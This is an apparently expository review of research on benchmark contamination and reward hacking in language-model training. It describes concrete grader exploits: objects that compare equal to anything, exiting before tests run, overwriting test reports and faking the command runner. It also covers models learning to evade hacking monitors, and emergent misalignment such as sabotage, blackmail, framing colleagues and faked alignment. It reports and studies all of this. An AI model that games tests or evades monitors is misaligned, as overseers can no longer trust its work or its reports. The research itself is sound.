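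The two tests seem to detect different kinds of memory. On newer bugs in the same projects, the models named the right file almost as often as on SWE-bench Verified, but their code overlapped with the original no more than it did elsewhere. Much of their success at naming files therefore probably came from knowing the projects, as an experienced Django developer would know where Django validates usernames. The higher overlap on SWE-bench Verified is better evidence that they remembered particular fixes. The comparison with other projects is imperfect because a project as large as PyTorch has more wrong files.

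In a third test, each model received only the code just before a passage that the fix had changed. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of these passages may be a single predictable line. Liang and colleagues report no comparable figure for other benchmarks, so it is hard to know how many exact matches to expect from a model that has not memorized the code.

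Prathifkumar and colleagues repeated the file test with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 and added bugs from 2025, after the models' training data ended. The 2025 bugs came from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new tasks. The researchers also used BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects.

| Source of the bugs | Named every changed file | Named at least one | Named at least one, given a list of files |
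|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 74% |

*Results for Claude 3.5. Those for Claude 3.7 were similar.*

The paper emphasizes the first column, where the model did more than five times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. But that column favors benchmarks whose fixes change only one file, and the difference between the first two columns suggests that such fixes are common in SWE-bench Verified and much less common in BeetleBox. The second column is fairer to the other benchmarks, and it shows a smaller but still large gap.

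The last column helps explain the gap. With a list of files, Claude 3.5 did slightly better on the bugs from January 2025 than on SWE-bench Verified, so those bug reports were not harder to understand. Without the list, its score fell by 52 points on the January bugs, compared with 11 points on SWE-bench Verified. It had evidently learned the files in SWE-bench's projects during training, but a model can learn a project's files without memorizing the fix for any particular bug.

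### OpenAI's case against its own benchmark

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. About a third of the 138 had tests that required details the description did not specify, such as the name of a new function. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description did not mention.

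About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so further progress would soon have depended on tasks that an honest solution could hardly pass.

Memory is especially useful when tests require details that the task description omits. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Training on tasks like these would reward recall, because remembered solutions would pass the faulty tests and honest ones would mostly fail.

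OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the original fix and could change its approach after each answer. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. The three questioned models could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

Some published examples are stronger evidence than others that a model memorized the fix. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash described the bug and gave both corrected lines with their line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, but the fix had deleted that comment, so the model could have learned it from any older copy of Astropy. The question had also already said what the fix was meant to stop. This example therefore shows that the model remembered the project's code, but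 not necessarily the fix.

OpenAI says that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, but it does not say how much more likely, how many tasks each model remembered, or how much remembering them raised its score. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same method found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete fix. That benchmark had a separate leak through the repository history in its containers.

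### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

Reinforcement learning can apparently bring out stored knowledge even when the reward contains no information about the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several kinds of reward. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which it had scored 49.4% before this training.

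| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly gained nothing from the uninformative rewards, and some got worse. The Qwen model gained 10.2 points from random rewards on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On AIME 2025, held after the model was trained, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each competition has only 30 problems, so this difference alone is weak evidence of memorization.

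In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models for memorization by giving them the first 60% of each question and checking whether they could complete it word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

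Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, and Llama to 2.4%. One question was cut off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". A related model, Qwen2.5-7B, completed the original question, which was about powers of 2, and solved it. Llama made up a different question. A model cannot work out the missing words through mathematical skill, so this is strong evidence that the benchmark was in the Qwen models' training data.

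Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data, such as long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes. The answers are awkward decimals, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, correct rewards improved its performance steadily. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

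The replicator equation does not explain why random rewards should help. Every strategy receives the same reward on average, so L − H is zero and no strategy should spread. Wu and colleagues' explanation depends on the limit that GRPO, the training method used here, places on how far an update can move each token's probability.

With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6. GRPO ignores only upward pushes above the band and only downward pushes below it. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so the two limits balance. But a token that starts at 0.85 has a band from 0.68 to 1.02. Its probability cannot exceed 1, so only the lower limit affects it, and on balance training makes the token more likely. The same applies to any token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

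Random rewards would therefore reinforce whatever the model was already nearly certain of. Wu and colleagues argue that on MATH-500 this is often a memorized answer. In the ten-step calculations, a typical token starts with a probability near 0.5, so random rewards don't reinforce it in this way.

Part of Qwen's improvement comes simply from learning to use the standard chat format. Before training, the model scores lower with that format than without it. According to Wu and colleagues, much of the apparent gain only brings the model back to its original score without the format.

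The new problems differ from MATH-500 in kind as well as date. Qwen may have habits that help with competition problems but not with long arithmetic, in which case random rewards would fail on the new problems even if memory played no part in the old ones. In a revision from February 2026, Shao and colleagues also attribute the gains to the limits in GRPO, but argue that these can amplify a way of working. Their example is Qwen's habit of writing Python code in its reasoning without running it, which rose from 65% of answers to more than 90%. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%.

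*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the memory explanation with evidence from inside the model. After training with uninformative rewards, Qwen assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of questions and answers. The researchers traced the retrieval of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers. They also found signs of the same contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B.

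But Yan and colleagues selected the questions for these tests by treating any whose answer changed from wrong to right during training as leaked, and a change in format or method could also have that effect. One of their two main benchmarks was MinervaMath, chosen because its scores had changed so much. In Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen could complete only 0.4% of MinervaMath's questions. Either the model remembered the answers without the exact wording of the questions, or a large gain is possible without much memorization.

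Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that neither earlier explanation is complete. They calculate that the effect of GRPO's limits is too weak to teach a model anything useful, although it does make the model's answers more uniform. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so contamination of the Qwen mathematics models cannot be the whole explanation. Their experiments, too, rely mainly on MATH-500.

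*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, described the question as still open in October 2026 and noted that the studies used different prompts, limits and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), from the same month, trained a model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. A random string has no stored answer, so in this case the instruction probably brought out a general way of working.

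Wu and colleagues' completion test is good evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500, but weaker evidence that memorization caused most of its gain from random rewards. A more direct test would divide MATH-500 into questions Qwen can and cannot complete, then compare how much random rewards improve its accuracy on each group.

### Bets on matches already played

A model can also remember how events turned out. Zarov and colleagues found a possible case of this in one of the Avalon environments, where agents bet on past cricket matches. The agents' bets won 61.8% of the time, while the market odds implied a win rate of 57.5%. The market was calibrated, meaning outcomes it rated at 57.5% happened about that often. Zarov and colleagues call the result "consistent with hindsight from pre-training", the first and largest stage of a model's training.

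The number of bets is not reported. With 100 independent bets, luck alone would produce a lead this large about one time in five, and with 1,000 bets about one time in 300. The bets may not have been independent, since training repeated each task 16 times and several bets could depend on the same match.

Even a lead too large to be luck would not prove that the agents remembered the results. The agents chose which bets to make, and a skilled bettor could pick out matches that the market misjudged, even if the market was accurate overall. The environment might also have leaked later information, such as player statistics that already included the match. Matches played after the model's training data ended would provide a better test. If the lead disappeared on those matches, memory would be the most likely explanation, but Zarov and colleagues report no such comparison.

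Zarov and colleagues altered the historical storms in a simulator for catastrophe insurance so that agents could not identify the season. Without this change, an agent that recognized the 2005 Atlantic season could buy cover before Hurricane Katrina arrived. The alteration leaves the memory in place but makes it useless, much as sticky actions did with the Brute's memorized moves. The changes have to be large enough to prevent recognition but small enough to keep the storms realistic. Zarov and colleagues do not report how the agents performed before and after the change, so the example shows a precaution but does not establish that the agents had used their memory.

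Cricket matches are harder to disguise, because removing the names of teams and players would keep the model from recalling the result but also from using what an honest forecaster would know about them.

### Keeping answers out of training data

The other approach is to restrict access earlier, so that the answers never enter the weights. A developer can search the training data for known test questions and delete any matches. This catches exact copies and reposted files but, like a content filter on a search tool, it misses paraphrases and translations and sometimes removes legitimate text. Wu and colleagues say removing benchmark problems from a large collection of web pages is notoriously difficult.

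A filter also works only for tests that exist when the developer applies it. The fixes used in SWE-bench had often been public for years, so a model could have learned a fix before anyone made it a test question. GPT-5.2 knew that edit_only appeared in Django's release notes, which a search for SWE-bench's own text would probably have left in the training data. To remove every source of the answer, the developer would have to remove the notes and all later versions of Django, and the model would then know little about the software that people use today.

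Marker strings, or canary strings, make filtering easier because developers can delete any document that contains one. OpenAI recommends strictly filtering out marked documents and protecting published files with a password. Developers can also use a marker to check whether a model trained on marked documents, because a model that can reproduce the marker has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it.

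But markers depend on every developer's cooperation, and they protect only the documents that carry them. Reposted copies may have lost the marker. Translations and forum discussions of a question usually have none, and neither does the software project used to create a bug-fixing task.

Private tests give stronger protection because there is no public copy to collect. OpenAI points to GDPval, for which professionals write tasks from their own fields and trained reviewers grade the results, an approach it describes as resource-intensive. The protection weakens once evaluators send the questions to a model on its developer's servers, since the developer could keep them and train on them. If a private task draws on a public project, a model can also still benefit from what it knows about that project.

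Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find, as it does with a private answer key. Three experts reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but many faults remained.

A model cannot have memorised the published answer to a task that appeared after its training data ends, provided that the cut-off date is accurate and the answer did not appear earlier somewhere else. It may still have learned about the project in training, which probably helped the models that Liang and colleagues tested to find the right file in 50 to 68% of newer bugs. Using new tasks also works only temporarily. The SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025 were new to Claude 3.5, but a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on them.

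Someone therefore has to keep finding and checking new tasks, and each batch tends to be small. The September 2025 set had only 50 bugs, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Scores from different months are also hard to compare, because one batch may be harder than another.

A program can generate unlimited new problems, as Wu and colleagues' program did. This needs very few resources and works for both training and testing. But the program must be able to calculate the right answer, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for a realistic bug in a large project.

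A developer could try to block an answer inside the network after the model has learned it. In an early example, Yan and colleagues weakened certain neurons and suppressed performance that came from contamination. This method requires access to the weights. They also found that the relevant parts of the network depend on the dataset, so a developer would have to locate them again for other material.

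## What models learn from leaks, and remedies other than closing them

A memorized answer helps only when the same question comes up again, but a model that earns reward by copying answers may also learn a broader habit, such as looking for a shortcut before attempting the work. When a leak stays open during training, the most direct loss is the skill the task was meant to teach. In *Countdown-Code*, where models could either solve arithmetic puzzles or rewrite the files that checked them, some models stopped producing correct solutions once hacking became their main strategy. It is less clear whether the damage spreads to behavior unrelated to tests.

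### From rigged tests to sabotage

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to reward hack can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. The description here is based on accounts by later teams that tried to reproduce the result, including Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic's team first told a model about three hacks, either in its prompt or through further training on invented articles and research papers. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training environments, where the hacks worked. The model could pass the tests by writing a program that returned an object that compared as equal to anything, exited with a success code before the tests ran,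 or changed the test report to "passed".

Models that discovered the hacks later misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming. They pretended to accept their training goals, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces many others.

All three hacks defeat the grader without reading a stored answer, so applying the result to leaks is an inference. The inference is plausible because both kinds of hack earn reward for work the model did not do. But Golechha and colleagues suspect that misalignment spreads when a model learns to see itself as one that does bad things, and a model that takes solution.py for a legitimate hint has less reason to see itself that way. The model in the experiment also knew about the hacks in advance. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking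 Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover them without being told.

Three attempts to reproduce the effect in openly available models had different results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and hinted at the hacks in the prompt. The model could hack by quitting before the tests ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. They scored misalignment as the average of ten measures, each from 0 to 1. In five runs where the model learned to hack, it scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and its misalignment rose as it learned. Misalignment stayed low in runs on a patched version of the environment, where neither hack worked.

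In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, models hacked consistently but showed misalignment much less consistently. The table lists every run in which a model learned the hacks only from invented documents and then used them.

| Model | General questions | Questions about alignment | Blackmail to stop a monitoring system | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
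| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

*Share of responses that a language-model judge classified as misaligned.*

In the last test, the model works as a trading assistant and can invent a rule violation by a human colleague to expand its own role. This scenario accounted for most of the overall increase. The smaller model also became somewhat more misaligned in comparison runs without working hacks, so hacking may not explain all of its misbehavior.

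The third study comes closest to testing leaks. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on varied programming tasks, without telling them about any hacks. In one group of tasks, one of GPT-OSS's two most common hacks was to read the stored expected outputs and return them, while Kimi mostly wrote the expected outputs directly into its programs. After training, both models also hacked more often in new environments, especially ones that resembled their training. But they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests of misalignment, apart from occasional failures on one test that Kimi had also failed before training.

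Both models can become misaligned, as they did when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on examples of insecure code. The researchers think reinforcement learning taught the models a collection of tricks without changing their general character, but acknowledge that they may not have trained them hard enough. The models learned to copy answers and defeat graders in the same runs, so the effect of copying alone is unknown. On present evidence, a leak left open in training is likely to produce a model that looks for leaks in similar tasks, but there is much weaker evidence that it would produce one that commits sabotage.

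### Why some models pick up the habit

A model may also pick up the habit from the examples it learns to imitate before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code*'s fine-tuning data came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated, unprompted, when it couldn't find a solution. The experimenters filtered the data in a common way, by keeping every attempt that passed the tests, including those that cheated. As a result, 1.2% of the examples demonstrated a hack.

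To separate the effect of the share of hacks from that of the amount of data, they then fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples containing 5, 10 or 20% hacks. Models started hacking sooner when the share was larger. In Qwen2.5-3B, hacking levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at 45 to 52% with the larger ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, it reached about 80% with all three shares. But the larger Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the original set, hardly hacked.

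The cheating that the models learned in training carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, a language-model judge checked the solutions that passed the visible tests. The share it flagged as cheating rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models had mostly rewritten the test file in training, but on HumanEval they copied expected values from the tests into their programs. This is some of the best evidence that models that learn to defeat graders can go on to use exposed answers, although the judge's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial.

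EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports difficulty in getting models to learn to hack. The non-profit research group built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, and tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models. Hacking grew very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told the model to look for hacks. The group then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering half of the exploit types and tested them on the other half. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to hack, each finding about 35% of the exploits when asked to. GPT-OSS was much more inclined to hack without being asked, exploiting about 25% of the problems compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen.

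Whether a model learns to hack also depends on how consistently an exploit works across problems. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, the smaller Qwen3-4B learned to hack in all ten unmonitored runs on hard programming problems, where a single trick, redefining the function that ran the tests, worked every time. EleutherAI's exploits varied from problem to problem, so a model that stumbled on one gained much less. Unlike a careless mistake in one task out of a thousand, a solution.py left in every task folder would resemble the single trick.

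### Penalties from a judge

A developer who can't close a leak, or doesn't know about it, can try to remove the model's incentive to use it. A monitor checks each rollout for signs of hacking, and the training program lowers the reward when the monitor flags a rollout. The monitor may be a language model or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* calculates that penalizing suspected hacks can make honest attempts more rewarding than hacking, even when the monitor makes mistakes. A program received a reward of 0.5 for running and another 3 for passing the tests, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a hack receives 3.5 when missed and 0.5 when caught, or 0.8 on average. When hacking typically began, honest attempts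 succeeded about 35% of the time and received about 1.25 on average, including penalties for false alarms.

If s is the honest success rate, honest work earns 0.2 + 3s under this scheme, so its advantage over hacking disappears when s falls to 20%. A monitor that discourages hacking on an easy task can therefore fail to do so on a hard one. The experiments partly support this. When the researchers added easier problems, the share of unmonitored runs that learned to hack fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking started about 70 steps later.

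The arithmetic assumes that the monitor's mistakes are random. The researchers simulated such monitors by flipping some of the correct labels. Even a simulated monitor with 70% accuracy matched or beat real judges and probes that were at least as accurate before training. With real judges and probes, the model learned during training to hack in ways that they missed, and most runs still ended in hacking.

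Better designs helped. The researchers lowered the alarm threshold, used a more capable judge and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. In a second environment, where a model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, these changes reduced hacking by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a third, which rewarded detailed biographies, the improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts, but an improved probe reduced the problem only slightly. Larger penalties were risky, and 40% of runs with the heaviest graded penalty ended with a model that gave almost no correct answers.

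A penalty works much better when detection is certain. Every hack in *Countdown-Code* required the model to edit a protected part of a file, which a simple file comparison can detect. Penalties there held hacking below 20% while honest performance kept improving, and they reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

Copying from a leak is harder to detect in the finished work, as with the bug fixes that Reflection AI's judge reviewed. An access log can reveal it, but a designer who knows which file to watch can usually remove that file. Penalties are more useful for sources that the agent also needs for honest work, such as a code-hosting site.

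### Permission to hack

In inoculation prompting, developers leave the leak and the reward in place but tell the model during training that using the hack is allowed. Because using the hack then breaks no rule, rewarding it should not teach the model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. The developers remove the permission after training.

According to Jose and Stastny, Anthropic's team found that its most reliable remedy was telling models during training that reward hacking is acceptable. Jose and Stastny's own experiment is the clearest open test of this remedy. One of their prompts told Llama that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Over five runs, models trained with such prompts learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack.

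Jose and Stastny then tried to give the permission in advance by training Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The trained model endorsed hacking, even in debates designed to change its stated opinion. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had not read the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs. The model's stated opinion of hacking was therefore a poor predictor of how learning to hack would affect it.

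Other teams have found less benefit from inoculation. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B once with each of six prompts, and the highest rates of blackmail and framing came from runs with permission to hack. This does not refute the other results, because the model was much smaller and each prompt was tested in only one run. Yudelson and Ivanov did the reverse and told a model partway through training that hacking was evil. If the theory behind inoculation is right, hacking in defiance of that message should have made the model more broadly misaligned. Its hacking fell briefly and then rose again, but no broader misalignment appeared.

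Inoculation's main failure as a remedy for leaks is that it does not protect the skill being taught. An agent with permission to copy solution.py still earns more by copying it than by trying to count the working days. In *Countdown-Code*, a model trained with permission to hack rarely hacked once the permission was gone, but its ability to solve the puzzles fell early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the hacked examples before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero and gave the best honest performance of any remedy, with about 78% of the puzzles solved.

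### A way to report a broken task

Some hacking begins when an agent can't pass an unfair test honestly and can otherwise only fail. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave agents a tool for reporting such problems to an independent authority. The study used nine of *EvilGenie*'s ambiguous problems, whose checks are faulty. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, or 360 runs per condition. Some agents also had a policy in their working folder that banned editing the tests and hard-coding outputs.

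| What the agent had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence in the prompt against hacking | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

Combining the tool and the policy eliminated hacking in six of the eight models without a detectable change in how many problems the agents solved. The policy did more than the tool on its own, so a clear prohibition accounted for much of the improvement. All 19 remaining hacks came from two Gemini models, and most involved editing test files. One of these models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither.

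The reports also helped the people running the tests find faults. Monitoring the agents' reasoning and code comments had already revealed many of them, but the reports added 10 percentage points to the share of runs in which a fault was found, and they were more accurate than the monitoring. A developer could use such reports to find and close leaks.

However, the study does not show that agents would report a leak. A faulty check gives an agent a reason to complain because it blocks honest work, but an agent that finds a forgotten solution.py can copy it and finish the task. Gomez also tested only finished models that had hacked in at least 8% of the initial runs. During training, reports would need a reward, because training will favor copying if it earns 0.9 on average and a report earns nothing. But if every report earns 1, an agent that solves only one task in five will report every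 task, so someone has to check that each report is true. Gomez notes that OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

### Closing leaks or changing the agent

Supporters of restriction argue that training can't reinforce copying if agents have no way to copy. By contrast, a judge has to recognize each hack after it happens, and inoculation has to change what the model learns from it. The most direct evidence comes from Jose and Stastny's patched environment, where the same model, trained on the same problems, stayed close to its original level of misalignment. In agents that had already been trained, Thaman's combined restrictions prevented most exploits with almost no loss of success. Even *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which set out to improve monitors, concludes that they cannot replace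 careful design of the environment.

Closing loopholes by hand is slow, but developers can automate part of the work. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a cycle of three language-model agents. One tries to earn the reward without doing the task, another changes the grader to block whatever the first has found, and a third checks that a legitimate solution still passes. The cycle repeats until the first agent finds no more loopholes or the budget runs out. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that weaker models can use this approach to make environments harder for stronger models to exploit. This is important because the agent in training may be more capable than any model available to test its tasks. The paper also warns that a repair can exclude legitimate solutions or change the task.

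Critics reply that an agent with a command line can take too many actions for anyone to block them all. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one environment so that no single hack would work on every task. Both models found one anyway, by replacing the program that ran the commands with a dummy that always reported success. Thaman also expects diminishing returns from restrictions as models find subtler exploits. Poolside relied on both an instruction and blocked sites.

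Gomez also argues that a developer who restricts access has to work against the agent's growing abilities, whereas a reporting channel makes use of them. Gomez cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and attributes it partly to tasks that were impossible as configured. The test included 198 tasks that no model had solved, and these accounted for 93% of the agents' discussion on their improvised message board. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. That is a good reason to provide an exit, but nobody has shown that the agents would have used one. Gomez's experiment also compared models from a single period, so it can't show that reporting channels will keep working as models improve.

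The critics also object that a closed environment hides what the agent would do in an open one. The fine-tuned models in *Countdown-Code* would have shown no hacking in a test without the loophole, although fine-tuning had primed several of them to learn it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tries to suppress hacking by altering a model's internal activity during training. For the same reason, it gives the model write access to the grader when measuring hacking, and removes that access when measuring programming skill.

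This objection bears on testing more than on training. A developer can close every known leak in the training tasks and still plant a leak in a separate test, where finding it earns no reward. EleutherAI plans to study such "canaries", easily hackable problems that would reveal when a model had begun to hack. A harder question for supporters of restriction, which EleutherAI also plans to test, is whether removing the easy hacks from training stops models from learning to hack or leaves them to learn it from the difficult hacks that remain.
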